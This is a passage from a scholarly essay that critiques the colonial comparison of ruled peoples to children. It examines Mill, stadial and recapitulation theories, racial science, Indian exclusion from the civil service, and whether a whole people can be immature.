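Jennifer Pitts argues that Mill avoided asking whether colonial rule was inherently prone to abuse, and that he contrasted barbarous and civilized societies only roughly, without explaining how one becomes the other. Chiu and Taylor answer the second criticism by piecing together an explanation from his books. In their account, the despot first teaches obedience and patient work. He then gives peasants secure land at a fixed rent, so that they profit from planning ahead and learn prudence and self-control.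 Next he encourages resistance to local tyrants and a sense of belonging to one nation, and finally he creates representative institutions. Chiu and Taylor call this despot "self-extinguishing" because by the end the people no longer need him.

This reply to Pitts is effective but incomplete. The peasant farming stage comes from Mill's *Principles of Political Economy*, and Chiu and Taylor fitted it into the sequence themselves. The lessons about local tyrants and national feeling come from the fourth chapter of *Considerations*, where Mill presents them more as cures for separate failings in a people than as steps in one sequence.

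British officials in India also showed how badly the sequence could go wrong. Chiu and Taylor recount that the officials wanted to give Bengal secure property in land, but mistook the *zemindars*, who collected rents for the sovereign, for a landed gentry and made them landlords. This created local lords, whereas the French kings in Mill's example had weakened them. Mill condemned the blunder and said that ordinary minds could not imagine social relations very different from their own. If he was right, foreign rulers are at a serious disadvantage as tutors of the societies they govern.

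Chiu and Taylor also ask why a despot would work towards his own removal. Rivalry with local lords might lead a king to give his subjects power, and a native ruler might care about people who share his language and religion. A foreign government may have neither motive. Mill saw that such a government was not responsible to the people it governed, but he placed great trust in well-chosen English officials. Chiu and Taylor find this surprising in a writer who warned, in *The Subjection of Women*, about the power of husbands over wives they often loved. They conclude that comparing colonial administrators with parents is even more troubling than comparing their subjects with children, because parents know and sympathize with their children.

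### Mill's line between child and adult

Sharon Stanley, in *John Stuart Mill, Children's Liberty, and the Unraveling of Autonomy* (2017), argues that Mill's line between children and adults fails even within one society. Mill denied liberty to children and expected adults to be independent, but Stanley says the discipline and socialization of childhood leave people incapable of that independence as adults. She prefers an ideal of *relational autonomy*, in which people direct their own lives with the help of their relationships. She thinks society should neither flatly deny liberty to children nor hold up absolute independence as the goal for adults.

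Mill could answer that adults need not meet his ideal. They only have to be capable of improving through discussion, and someone with a strict upbringing can still change her mind. But if he sets the standard low enough for the English to meet, he can hardly claim that Indians fall below it. Mill wrote that, on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are totally incapable of judging. He thought people make up for this by correcting their mistakes through discussion and experience, and he called this ability "a quality of the human mind", without confining it to Europeans.

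The evidence that makes Mill look tolerant also weakens his claim that India was in its nonage. When he defended the Indian colleges, he argued that judges needed to know Hindu and Muslim law, and he worried that Indians would see a sudden change of policy as an attempt to convert them. A country with legal scholars and a public whose suspicions the government has to consider seems capable of discussion. If Mill thought a small learned class was not enough, he did not apply that standard at home. Tunick notes that he thought poorly of the English working class's character, yet he refused to have its members "treated like children" and came to think that they should speak for themselves in Parliament.

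## The claim that colonized peoples were at a child's stage of development

Mill blamed institutions for what he saw as a people's backwardness. Other writers sought firmer evidence for premise 2 in two theories of development. *Stadial theory* holds that all societies pass through the same stages in the same order, and that some living peoples are at earlier stages than others. *Recapitulation theory*, which biologists have since abandoned, holds that an individual's growth repeats the evolutionary history of its ancestors.

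### Peoples as children of different ages

The German playwright Friedrich Schiller expressed stadial theory in 1789, in his first lecture as a professor at Jena. In the translation that Rollo quotes, he said that European seafarers had found societies at various levels of development, "as an adult might be surrounded by children of different ages". In his comparison, the children reminded the adult of what he had once been. Schiller suggested that a wise hand had preserved these "savage tribes" until Europeans were civilized enough to learn from them. He found the picture they gave of Europe's childhood embarrassing and dismal.

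Schiller was interested in these peoples as evidence about Europe's past. Wikipedia's *What Is, and to What End do We Study, Universal History?* recounts that he admitted historical sources were incomplete and wanted philosophy to connect the fragments into a system. Living peoples could fill some of the gaps. But the method becomes circular if someone then uses it to prove that those peoples are immature. People have seen countless infants become adults, but nobody had watched a society go through the whole sequence of stages. Writers built the sequence by ordering societies that existed at the same time, usually with their own at the end, and then used that order to decide which ones were young. The peoples of the Americas were also no younger than the Germans, since their ancestors had been living and learning for just as long.

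Authors could change the number of stages to suit themselves. *White World Order, Black Power Politics*, a history of American thinking about race and international relations, describes how the explorer and anthropologist John Wesley Powell turned the conventional three stages into four: savagery, barbarism, monarchy and "republikism". This put Victorian Britain a stage behind the United States. Powell designed the reservation system for the Utes and their neighbours, but he presumably did not think that Britain's lower stage entitled Americans to govern the British as wards.

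In the 1780s, Schiller's contemporary Johann Gottfried Herder offered educated Germans an alternative to the idea of history as a progression. He regarded history as an interaction of cultures and thought that people's actions have meaning only within their own culture. But he sometimes compared historical periods to the ages of life, so the two views were not completely separate.

The nineteenth-century American historian Francis Parkman used the comparison to draw conclusions about character. Writing about Pontiac, the Ottawa leader who fought the British in 1763, he claimed that barbarism "is to civilization what childhood is to maturity". He cited the novelist Walter Scott's remark that all children are natural liars, and concluded that all savages are prone to treachery, whatever their colour or lineage, including the barbarous ancestors of "our own frank and manly race".

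Pontiac's war fits this description badly. At Michilimackinac, a fort on the Great Lakes, Ojibwa players chased a ball up to the open gate, seized hatchets that women had hidden under their blankets, and captured the fort. The attack was deceitful, but it required many people to keep a secret and act together, which small children find hard. At Detroit, Pontiac fed his besieging army by requiring each French household to supply a quota of food. He paid with promissory notes drawn on birch bark and reportedly redeemed them all. Parkman admired this but thought it extraordinary in a people who "reject instruction", a trait that, if he was right about it, would also have made them poor pupils.

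Another problem with using stadial theory to defend empire is that it gives a guardian no obvious role. If every society passes through the same stages, Europe did too, and Schiller never mentions an older nation that raised it. A defender of empire could point to Rome, or argue that a guide helps a society develop faster. But he would then need evidence that foreign rule has this effect, and stadial theory does not provide any.

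### Rollo's homology thesis

Rollo considers Schiller and Parkman classic examples of his homology, the belief that education makes a child and a "savage" people fully human by the same process. This education was in faith in medieval Christianity, and in reason from the Enlightenment onwards. He concludes that colonial thinkers had to depict Indigenous peoples as children, and that the comparison was not just one insult among many. He traces the comparison to *misopedy*, his term for the denigration of children, which he believes is older than racism.

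Some of Rollo's evidence is good. The French sociologist Auguste Comte, who divided history into theological, metaphysical and scientific stages, held that to see the world theologically was to think as a child, and he denied that this was a metaphor. Rollo's thesis also helps explain why colonial governments took Indigenous children from their families and put them in schools. Parkman's indifference to colour shows that the comparison did not need a theory of race.

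Rollo's claim about origins is weaker. He concedes that nobody knows for certain how children came to represent the opposite of a political agent. He suggests that adults who profited from child labour wanted to justify it, which is plausible but hard to test. *A Queer History of Adolescence* contradicts his thesis, arguing that ideas about age were not the model for ideas about development. It quotes the historian Carolyn Steedman, who says that "childhood" described a relationship of dependence and weakness before it described a span of years. Rollo points out that the ancient Greeks used the same word, *pais*, for a child and a slave, but Steedman's view explains this just as well, since both were under a master.

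The same book has evidence that comparing a people with the young does not necessarily lead to ruling them. In the early nineteenth century, American and British newspapers often described the United States as adolescent and meant it as praise. They cited the "rights of adolescence" to justify self-government for former colonies. An American speaker in 1813 compared the country to the infant Hercules, who strangled a serpent in his cradle. By the middle of the century, some papers used the metaphor to argue for dependence instead. In 1845 the *New York Herald* complained that Florida had grown too big for its breeches in the first days of its adolescence, and in 1856 a Wisconsin paper wanted Congress to make laws for new territories until their adolescence was over.

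Rollo could reply that these were communities of settlers, and that the newspapers did not offer the rights of adolescence to the peoples the settlers displaced. That is fair, but it suggests that writers first decided who deserved self-government and then chose an age to match. If so, the comparison was less fundamental than Rollo thinks.

In biology, a homology also requires a common structure or origin. Comte had described a sequence of stages, but he had not shown why a child and a society would both follow it. In the 1860s the German biologist Ernst Haeckel seemed to have found a law that explained this.

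### Haeckel's law

Ernst Haeckel, who popularized Darwin's work, summed up his law in the phrase "ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny". *Ontogeny* is the growth of an individual, and *phylogeny* is the evolutionary history of its lineage. Oxford University Press' *Ernst Haeckel and the Biogenetic Law* sets out three rules behind the phrase:

1. **Correspondence:** each stage of an embryo matches the adult form of an ancestor. A fertilized human egg corresponds to a single-celled organism, and an embryo with gill slits corresponds to an adult fish.
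2. **Terminal addition:** a new species evolves when an embryo adds a stage to the end of its development. Humans appeared when the embryo of the highest ape went one step further.
3. **Truncation:** development can shorten the earlier stages, since otherwise a pregnancy would last an enormously long time.

Embryologists did not find all the predicted stages in every animal, but the truncation rule allowed Haeckel to say that development had cut the missing ones short.

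Terminal addition arranges living things in a single line, so in Haeckel's scheme a living animal can represent a stage that a "higher" animal has already passed through. In Darwin's theory, lineages branch, so chimpanzees and humans share an ancestor and neither is an earlier version of the other.

Haeckel also used the law against privilege. He ridiculed the nobility's claim to special status by asking whether everyone had not been a fish in the womb. The racial version of the theory required a longer argument:

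1. A white child's growth repeats the adult stages of its ancestors.
2. Living "savages" have stayed at one of those stages.
3. White children therefore pass through, and beyond, the stage at which savage adults stop.

Embryology could at most support step 1. Step 2 restates stadial theory, which embryology cannot test. Recapitulation theory therefore could not independently confirm that colonized peoples were immature, because applying it to them meant assuming that they were.

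### Adults compared with white children

In *Ever Since Darwin* (1977), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould describes how scientists searched human anatomy and behaviour, "from brains to belly buttons", for resemblances between colonized peoples and children. The naturalist Carl Vogt wrote in 1864 that the adult African "partakes, as regards his intellectual faculties, of the nature of the child". The philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that the intellectual traits of uncivilized people recur in civilized children. The American fossil hunter Edward Drinker Cope compared Stone Age cave art with the drawings of white children and of living "savages". The French anatomist Étienne Serres claimed that the distance between the navel and the penis, relative to height, stays small in Black men but increases as white boys grow.

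In 1890 the American anthropologist Daniel Brinton wrote that an adult who keeps more infantile traits is inferior to one who has developed beyond them. By this measure, he ranked Europeans first and Africans last.

These comparisons prove very little. Human bodies have so many features that anyone who compares two groups will find some in which the adults of one resemble the children of the other. To test the claim, someone would have had to choose the relevant features beforehand and count those that contradicted it. Many of the features also had no connection with the ability to govern. Serres's navel measurements, even if correct, would not have shown whether a person could manage his own affairs.

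Scientists used the same method to find childishness in other people they already considered inferior, including European women. Vogt thought that the skulls of European women resembled African skulls more than those of European men, and Cope argued that women's childlike anatomy showed their inferiority. Haeckel also ranked the Finns and the Irish low, according to Oxford University Press.

G. Stanley Hall, the first president of Clark University, applied the law to the mind. He held that children's mental growth repeats the mental history of the human race, so a child thinks like both its earliest ancestors and living "savages". Garrison (2006), in *Ontogeny Recapitulates Savagery*, traces how Hall drew on biology, anthropology, criminology and psychiatry to place teenagers alongside "savages", criminals and lunatics on the lower levels of an evolutionary scale. Garrison thinks this kind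 of reasoning had dramatic implications for colonial policy and Western schools.

Hall's two-volume *Adolescence* (1904) included a chapter called "Ethnic psychology and pedagogy, or adolescent races and their treatment". The title shows that he considered the comparison a practical guide. In 1910 he founded the *Journal of Race Development*.

People who spoke of "child races" in this period were therefore repeating respectable science. *White World Order, Black Power Politics* makes this point about the economist J. A. Hobson, who used the idea in *Imperialism* (1902). Hobson was a famous critic of empire, so even opponents of empire could accept this part of the case for it. In 1930 John H. Harris still referred in earnest to "the backward or child races". About ten years later, critics were calling the phrase "a patronizing metaphor".

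### A child who could never grow up

A baby's skull is made of separate plates, and the seams between them, called sutures, close with age. Some scholars claimed that the sutures closed early in Africans, stopping their mental growth at puberty. The political scientist Paul Reinsch was among those who drew on Hall and his students for this idea, although evidence against it was already accumulating.

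If the claim about skulls had been true, it would have been strong evidence for premise 2, because it would have identified a physical cause that kept the adults of a whole race at the mental level of children. But it would also have refuted premise 3, that the lack is temporary and guidance ends it, because teaching could not remove that physical cause. People whose minds stopped growing at puberty would be more like the people Locke thought needed guardians for life than like the children he described.

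Defenders of empire could avoid this difficulty by saying that the race, not the individual, was the child. Reinsch attributed Africans' supposed backwardness more to inherited social, political and climatic conditions than to individual capacity. He suggested that if those conditions changed, even the structure of Africans' skulls might change over time.

The American clergyman Josiah Strong argued similarly when the United States was debating whether to annex the Philippines. Opponents of annexation quoted the statesman Henry Clay, who had said that God would not create a race incapable of self-government. Strong answered that Clay did not know modern science. He said that races develop over centuries as individuals do over years, so an undeveloped race is no more a reproach to God than an undeveloped child.

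This version saves premise 3, but it makes foreign rule much less like parenthood. If a race takes centuries to mature, every Filipino alive in Strong's time would remain a ward until death. A father who makes his daughter go to school can tell her that she will be glad of it when she is older, but under Strong's argument one person is restricted so that a distant descendant might one day be free. Foreign rule might bring the living generation other benefits, such as better roads or medicine, but adults can enjoy those without a guardian.

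Reinsch did not even promise the descendants full independence. He recommended railways and other infrastructure, metal money, and respect for tribal institutions, and assured his readers that none of this meant Africans could hold political power over whites.

Anyone who expected a race to mature biologically over centuries had to explain how improvements would accumulate. Many scholars relied on *Lamarckism*, the belief that children inherit characteristics their parents acquired during life. One anthropologist, for example, explained the supposed Jewish nose as the inherited result of a habitual expression of indignation.

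### How the theory collapsed

Recapitulation was disputed before Haeckel gave it a slogan. In 1808 a writer named Walther claimed that the human foetus takes the form of a worm and then passes through the stages of an insect and a mollusc. The embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer attacked such ideas in 1828, and Davidson's *The Recapitulation Theory and Human Infancy* (1914) lists von Baer's objections. One is that embryos may have yolk sacs but no adult animal has one, so an embryo with a yolk sac can't be repeating the adult form of any animal.

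Von Baer described development more accurately. The embryos of related animals look alike at first and then become more different. Fish and human embryos both have gill slits, which become gills in fish and parts of the jaw and ear in humans. A human embryo resembles a fish embryo for a while, but never an adult fish. If development works like this, there is no reason to expect a white child to pass through the condition of an African adult, and step 1 of the racial argument fails.

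He also mocked the theory by imagining textbooks written by birds. The birds observe that humans have only thin feather-shafts on their bodies, and conclude that fledglings in the nest are more advanced than humans will ever be. The same criticism applies to Powell, who put his own form of government at the top of the scale.

Haeckel's law became popular despite all this. In the mid-1890s the British embryologist Adam Sedgwick pointed out the growing number of exceptions to it, and by 1922 Walter Garstang had a better account of how changes in development produce changes in evolution. Davidson, who taught education at Stanford, wrote for students of childhood who had heard "disquieting rumors" about the theory. He thought they should either find out the true value of the principles they borrowed from biology or stop using them.

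Genetics further weakened the theory of recapitulation. Gould explains that recapitulation requires development to speed up over evolutionary time, because otherwise there would be no room to add new stages at the end. After scientists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on heredity in 1900, they came to understand that genes control the rates at which bodies develop. A genetic change can slow development as easily as speed it up, so there is no general law of acceleration.

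Mendel's followers also undermined the belief that habits are inherited, which Reinsch's hope for African skulls depended on. By 1907 the sociologist Carl Kelsey had argued that because parents do not pass on what they acquire, the case for educating everyone was stronger and the case for believing in superior and inferior races was weaker. A baby inherits neither its ancestors' schooling nor their lack of it, so a Filipino child did not have centuries of biological development to catch up on and might learn in one childhood whatever an American child could.

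Genetics did not refute racism as such, and many people still claimed that fixed hereditary differences made one race less intelligent than another. But that claim does not support the comparison with children, because it describes a permanent inferiority rather than a stage that people grow out of.

The anthropologist Franz Boas, who had once worked for Hall at Clark, made a different argument against the theory. In 1894 he considered why some colonized peoples had not absorbed European civilization as fully as earlier peoples had absorbed the civilizations they met. He pointed to disease, to European factory goods that put native craftsmen out of work, and to the number of European invaders. Like Las Casas, he thought Europeans had mistaken the effects of their own arrival for the natural condition of the people they found.

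Boas also argued that no civilization is the work of a single people, because ideas spread through contact. If a society's technology and institutions depend heavily on which neighbours it has had, they do not show how far it has advanced through the stages that, according to stadial theory, every society must pass through. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois took a similar approach in his essay *The Development of a People* (1904), which explains the conditions of Black Americans in the rural South by their history and never uses the word "race".

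According to *White World Order, Black Power Politics*, an ideological opposition to racism ultimately drove Boas. His motives do not settle whether he was right, though a critic might suspect him of bias. Historians can check whether epidemics and cheap imports disrupted a society, just as anatomists could check when skull sutures closed.

### Bolk's reversal

In the 1920s, recapitulation gave way to a theory that reversed the meaning of childlike traits. The Dutch anatomist Louis Bolk argued that humans had evolved by *neoteny*, keeping into adulthood features that their ancestors had only when young. Gould accepts the general idea and gives the rounded skull, small jaws and relative hairlessness of human adults as examples. If humans evolved this way, adults with more childlike traits would be more advanced.

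Gould treats this reversal as a test of whether racial science followed the evidence. For half a century, scientists had collected data supposedly showing that adults of "lower" races resembled white children. Anyone who trusted those data and accepted Bolk's theory should have concluded that the "lower" races were superior. Bolk instead ignored the old data and looked for ways in which white adults resemble Black children, such as shorter skulls and less prominent jaws. In 1926 he wrote that Africans pass before birth through a stage that has become the final one for whites. Brinton had ranked Africans last on the grounds that they developed too little. Bolk reversed that reasoning but still ranked them below whites.

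Gould concludes that a prior belief in Black inferiority determined which facts the scientists selected. This is persuasive because the theory and the data had both changed, yet scientists still ranked white people above Black people. By Bolk's standard, East Asians should also have outranked Europeans, and women should have outranked men. Bolk avoided both conclusions, but the English writer Havelock Ellis, an early supporter of neoteny, accepted them, which shows that a scientist could accept the theory's implications. Yet even Ellis wrote that African children are about as intelligent as European children but become "stupid and obtuse" as they grow up.

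These measurements were supposed to be the evidence for premise 2, but they could not support it if scientists were choosing them to fit the conclusion. Gould's example does not by itself prove that the ranking was false, since people can believe something true for bad reasons.

Bolk's theory also fails as a defence of colonial guardianship. He considered white adults the most childlike, so if childlike adults need guardians, white adults would need them most. If Africans had developed too far, as he claimed, schooling could not reverse that. Bolk thought other races might one day reach the level of whites, but only if evolution slowed their development further.

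Similar arguments survived into the 1970s. In 1971 the psychologist Hans Eysenck wrote that African and Black American babies developed motor skills faster than white babies, and that fast early development correlated with lower IQ scores later. He cited the general view that species with longer infancies are more intelligent. Gould replied that the correlation might not be causal. Even if environment caused the whole difference in IQ, fast motor development would correlate with lower scores because it was more common in the group with the worse environment.

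In 1979 the anthropologist C. R. Hallpike revived the comparison with children without relying on skulls or embryos. Rollo describes how Hallpike applied Jean Piaget's stages of child development to unschooled rural peoples and likened the thinking behind their shared beliefs to that of Western children between two and seven. But adults without schooling have run farms, arranged marriages and settled quarrels over land throughout history, and nobody would leave a six-year-old to do any of these things. A scale that puts those adults and a six-year-old at the same stage doesn't measure the ability to manage one's own affairs, and it is the lack of that ability that justifies giving someone a guardian.

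## Whether a whole people can be immature

Writers who ranked peoples by their stage of development seldom said exactly who was immature. A child is one person with one birthday, while Mill's India contained some two hundred million people of every age and degree of ability. Premise 2, that "this people" lacks the capacities self-government needs, could therefore mean at least three things:

1. Every adult in the people is immature.
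2. The average adult is immature.
3. The people as a collective lacks the institutions for governing itself, whatever its members are like.

If every adult in a colonized people were as incapable as a child, every adult would need a guardian, and the comparison with parents would have some basis. If this were true on average but not of everyone, it would justify guardians only for the adults who were incapable. A lack of institutions would be a reason to help set up courts, an assembly or a treasury, but it would not give anyone a parent's authority over a farmer's marriage or savings.

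Defenders of empire used all three meanings and often switched between them. The title to rule that Vitoria considered doubtful applied only if all the inhabitants lacked intelligence. The scientists who measured skulls compared groups and then described whole races as childlike. Mill wrote that "the race itself" was in its nonage, which sounds like a claim about the group as a whole, but he used it to deny liberty to each member.

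### Every adult, or the average one

A single competent adult refutes the claim that every adult in a people is immature, and Las Casas could point to kings and judges. The claim is also doubtful for any people that has lasted for generations, because infants cannot raise themselves. Such a people must have had plenty of adults who kept children alive, taught them a language and a trade, and judged when they were old enough to marry. Since these are a guardian's tasks, the adults who performed them can hardly all have needed guardians themselves.

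A defender of empire could argue more plausibly that a ruled people is less able than its rulers on average. The following example grants this purely for the sake of argument, since the measurements described in the last section gave no good reason to believe it. The example also treats the ability to run one's affairs as a single quantity, although competence depends on the task.

Suppose that adults' ability follows a bell curve in both peoples, and that 10% of the ruling people fall below the threshold for running their own affairs. The threshold is then 1.28 standard deviations below their average (about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average). If the ruled people's average is half a standard deviation lower, the same threshold is only 0.78 standard deviations below it, and about 22% of them fall short.

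Of a million adults from each people, about 220,000 of the ruled and 100,000 of the rulers would need a guardian. A government that puts the whole ruled people under guardianship also restricts the 780,000 adults who do not need a guardian, between three and four for every one who does. The 100,000 among the rulers who need one stay free. Nearly a third of the ruled are abler than the average member of the ruling people.

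Some defenders might claim that the gap is larger than half a standard deviation. If it were 1.28 standard deviations, the ruled people's average would be exactly at the threshold, and half of them would still pass. With a gap of two standard deviations, about a quarter would.

In the original example, the sensible policy in both countries is to find the adults who can't cope and appoint someone to look after them. The ruled people would need about twice as many guardians as the rulers would, but they have 780,000 competent adults of their own to choose from. The difference in averages is not a reason for the guardians to be foreigners.

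### The comparison with age limits

A defender of empire can reply that every country uses equally blunt rules. The law denies a vote to a clear-headed girl of fifteen and gives one to a foolish man of forty. Governments don't test everybody, because testing would be expensive and whoever wrote the test could rig it. If lawmakers may use age as a rough sign of ability, even though it misjudges many people, why can't they use ancestry? This is a serious reply, since a rule isn't unjust merely because it excludes some competent people.

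Age limits differ from rule by ancestry because everyone passes through childhood. If the age of majority is twenty-one, a woman who lives to seventy spends twenty-one years as a minor and forty-nine as an adult, whoever her parents were. A girl of fifteen has fewer rights than a man of forty, but he was once fifteen and she can expect to be forty. Under rule by ancestry, one woman may have forty-nine years of adult freedom and another none at all, because her ancestry does not change as she ages.

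Lifetime equality is only approximate, since a boy who dies at twelve never gains adult rights. It is also not enough to make a rule fair. A country that enslaved all its citizens between the ages of thirty and forty would treat them equally over their lives and still wrong every one of them. Age limits are defensible because small children need looking after, and because a badly placed limit burdens everyone in turn. Neither defence applies to the ancestry rule in the example, which wrongly classifies 78% of the people it applies to and never applies to the rulers.

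The defender might answer that a people will also come of age one day, but the individuals who wait would not be the ones who benefit, as with Strong's slowly maturing races.

### Passing the rulers' own examination

Someone who uses ancestry only as a rough sign of ability should stop using it wherever a better test is available. From 1855 the British used such a test, a competitive examination in London, to choose members of the Indian Civil Service, the small corps of officials who ran India.

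In 1793 the British reserved the important administrative posts in India for Europeans. According to *Indians and the Indian Civil Service, 1853–1879* (1967), they thought Indians lacked political reliability, personal morality and familiarity with Western principles of justice. The government later replaced this ban with promises of equality, and Indians could enter the civil service by examination. Those who passed had met, in English, a standard set by the British themselves.

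Patel, in *Dadabhai Naoroji believed the Indian civil service was the reason for India's poverty*, describes how the India Office kept the first Indian candidate, Rustomji Hirjibhai Wadia, from sitting the civil service examination in 1859 by lowering the age limit at the last minute. The politician Dadabhai Naoroji took up his case without success. In 1863 Satyendra Nath Tagore became the first Indian to pass, coming forty-third of the fifty successful candidates, with the year's highest marks in Sanskrit and Arabic. That October the maximum mark for Sanskrit fell from 500 to 375, according to an indignant 1869 article in Dickens Journals Online, an archive of magazines that Charles Dickens edited. The age limit fell again in 1865, to twenty-one.

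In June 1869, 323 candidates competed for fifty places, and four Indians succeeded. One of them, Romesh Chunder Dutt, came third. The Civil Service Commissioners, who ran the examination, then questioned the ages of the other three and struck two of them off the list.

One was Surendranath Banerjea, who had come thirty-eighth. When he entered the University of Calcutta in December 1863, he had given his age as sixteen, meaning, as was customary, that he was in his sixteenth year. The commissioners took him to mean that he had already turned sixteen, which would have made him too old in 1869. Dickens Journals Online reports that they treated this entry as "formal and authentic evidence" and gave it more weight than his father's sworn statement. The other man, a Mr Thakur from Bombay, was young enough by either count. The commissioners excluded him by taking the year of his birth from one document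 and the month from another.

Banerjea went to court. According to Dickens Journals Online, the Lord Chief Justice summed up the commissioners' position as "Any evidence you may adduce, we shall set at nought." South Asian Britain, a biographical website, records that Banerjea won his case in 1870 and became an assistant magistrate in Sylhet, Bengal, the following year.

The case is good evidence that a qualified Indian could be kept out, but weaker evidence of why. The commissioners may have been stubborn about paperwork, and an English court corrected them. Lower age limits also affected English candidates, but they were harder on Indians, who had to travel to England and compete in a foreign language. In an 1893 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, a Mr Paul put the cost of coming to England on the mere chance of a place at £1,000.

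Some officials were open about their motives. In 1872 Sir John Strachey, an influential member of the government in India, was prepared to declare Indians ineligible for important administrative posts. *Indians and the Indian Civil Service* quotes his reason as "political expediency". Someone who believes no Indian can do the work does not need this reason, because the examination would keep them all out.

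The House of Commons voted in 1893 to hold the Indian Civil Service examinations in India and England at the same time. According to Hansard, Paul was still asking the government a year later when it would act on the vote. The nationalist Lajpat Rai reports in *The Political Future of India* that on 1 April 1913 only 46 of the service's 1,319 members, or about 3.5%, were Indian.

Banerjea's later dismissal is a less reliable example of exclusion. In 1874 the government removed him for falsely recording that a man accused of stealing a boat had absconded. Some historians have blamed racial discrimination. Biswas, in *S.N. Banerjea epitomized the brahmanical numbness to injustice*, argues that he deserved it because the false entry denied justice to the poor boatman who had brought the complaint. Biswas compares him with a magistrate named Leeds, who fined a barrister only thirty rupees for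 an assault after which the barrister's groom died. The Viceroy, Lord Lytton, had Leeds reprimanded and barred him from taking charge of a district for at least a year. If Biswas is right, Banerjea was an adult who did his job badly, which was a reason to discipline him, as Lytton disciplined Leeds, but not to place his nation under a guardian.

Even if Banerjea had kept his post, he could have applied the laws of British India but not voted for the government that made them. The British candidates he had beaten were not placed under anyone's guardianship. A defender of empire could accept all this and say that Banerjea's talents were irrelevant, because a few clever individuals do not make a whole people able to govern itself.

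### "A hundred tribes but no people"

Sultan (2020), in *Waiting for the People*, finds this argument throughout nineteenth-century writing on India. In the 1860s the historian Edwin Arnold boasted that the British were making a people where there had been "a hundred tribes but no people". Mill thought representative government required a people willing to accept it, and both willing and able to preserve it and perform the duties it imposed. Sultan argues that Mill attributed these qualities to a people as a whole and thought they depended on its stage of civilization.

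Liberals who held that everyone has a capacity for reason could deny self-government to much of the world because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they added that this capacity emerges only at a certain stage of history. But this turns a claim about a society back into a claim about each of its members, and Banerjea and Dutt had disproved that claim in their own cases.

Some opponents of British rule also accepted that India was not yet a people. The nationalist Bipin Chandra Pal wrote in 1887 that British rule was bringing the Indian people into existence. The idea therefore deserves an answer, which depends on whether a group can lack an ability that its members have.

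The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a whole people can be immature. In their account, a group counts as an agent if it can form judgments and aims and act on them fairly consistently. Having sensible members does not guarantee this. For example, a council of three might have to decide whether to build a canal. All three agree that they should build it if and only if a drought is coming and the canal would hold water.

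| | Is a drought coming? | Would the canal hold? | Should we build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member's answers are consistent, the council has contradicted itself by voting that both conditions hold and also voting against building the canal. List and Pettit proved that this problem is not limited to simple majority voting. When questions are connected in this way, a procedure that gives members equal influence and settles each question by the same rule, using only the opinions on that question, cannot guarantee consistent answers to all of them, even if every member's opinions are consistent.

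So it makes sense to say that a people of capable adults might be unable to act together. But the result applies to the House of Commons as much as to a village council, so it doesn't support ranking civilizations. To address the conflict, the three councillors could vote only on the drought and the canal's soundness and let the decision follow from those votes, or they could discuss the conflict and vote again. A foreign governor who took over would probably make more consistent decisions, but the council would be no better at making its own.

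The best case for temporary foreign rule is probably a country in the middle of a civil war, which may need outsiders to keep order until its inhabitants can choose a government. This case depends on a breakdown of government, not on any likeness between adults and children. Similarly, a court can sometimes appoint an outsider to run a company for a while when its directors are deadlocked. The outsider manages the company's business but has no say in how the shareholders bring up their children. In the same way, a breakdown of government gives foreign rulers no reason to decide what people should believe or how they should live.

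Mill accepted something like this distinction in Europe. He thought France was about as civilized as England, but that the French love of distinction and political power made representative government work badly there. He did not suggest a foreign despot for France, or for the English working class, which he did not think fit to hold the predominant power. He wanted to bring workers into the electorate gradually, with educational qualifications. As Sultan points out, Mill did not think the workers' backwardness disqualified the English as a people from self-government.

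Some Indian thinkers questioned the standard itself. In the early twentieth century, federalists such as R. K. Mukerjee argued that a people can have many wills and need not speak with a single voice, although Sultan finds that they also kept hoping for one. B. R. Ambedkar, who presented the draft constitution of independent India, warned that Indians were still not a people fit for democracy. He doubted that historical progress would remove the conflicts between India's groups, and wanted political arrangements to deal with them. He agreed with Arnold that something was missing, but he helped write a constitution under which Indians would govern themselves.

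### Governments that conquest removed

Historians can also check the claim that a people lacks institutions, and many colonized societies had governments before Europeans took over. Sultan recounts that eighteenth-century British theorists of empire tried to derive Britain's right to rule India from the constitution of the Mughal Empire, which they could do only if they thought the Mughals had a lawful government. But in 1833 Macaulay told Parliament that the British had found the Indian people "ground down to dust". He wondered whether the disorder between the Mughal decline and British rule had thrown them back by centuries. If it had, that period was a poor guide to what Indians could do in peacetime. The East India Company's own wars had also contributed to the disorder.

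Elsewhere colonial powers broke up governments that local people had just created. In 1871 Fante chiefs and educated townsmen on the Gold Coast, in what is now Ghana, adopted a written constitution for a confederation with an assembly and plans for roads and schools. British officials arrested its leaders. In January 1899 Filipinos proclaimed a republic with a constitution and an elected congress, and the United States destroyed it in the war that began the following month. Nobody knows how well either government would have worked, but a ruler who has removed a people's institutions cannot use their absence as evidence that the people could not create any.

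Foreign rule could also prevent institutions from developing by keeping local people out of office. Naoroji later called one result a "moral drain". British officials gained years of experience at India's expense and took it home when they retired, while Indians had few chances to gain any. In 1868 Naoroji had said that no greater calamity could befall India than for England to leave, and he was willing to let the British keep some of the highest posts. Patel shows that he had dropped this concession by 1871, when he told a parliamentary committee that the government should appoint Indians to "all grades" of its service.

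## When a people would count as grown up

Premise 3 is that a colonized people's incapacity is temporary and that guidance ends it. Parents who say this about a child can support it, because the child's body and brain mature whether or not the parents want them to, and the law sets an age after which the child no longer needs their permission. A daughter of twenty-one can leave home even if her father thinks, perhaps rightly, that she is still foolish.

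A people has no birthday on which it comes of age, and it does not mature as a body does. Babies replace the old people who die, so after a century of foreign rule a country has much the same mix of ages as before. It may gain schools, newspapers or a parliament in that time, but somebody has to decide when it has enough of these to govern itself, and under tutelage the colonial ruler decides.

In August 1917 Edwin Montagu, the British minister responsible for India, promised Parliament the "gradual development of self-governing institutions" there. *The Announcement of August 20th, 1917* (2011) quotes his statement, which included the phrase "progressive realization" but no date. Time magazine later pointed out that Britain itself would judge "the time and the measure" of each step. Shortly after the Viceroy committed India to the Second World War, the magazine concluded that the time had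 been long and the measure small. That is a little harsh, because elected Indian ministers had run provincial governments since 1937, but the Viceroy had not consulted them about the war.

### The guardian's calculation

A guardian can make two mistakes. One is to release a people that is not ready, and the resulting harm, C1, might be disorder, bad laws or civil war. The other is to keep ruling a people that is ready. The harm then, C2, is the loss of its members' freedom and of whatever they would have done with it.

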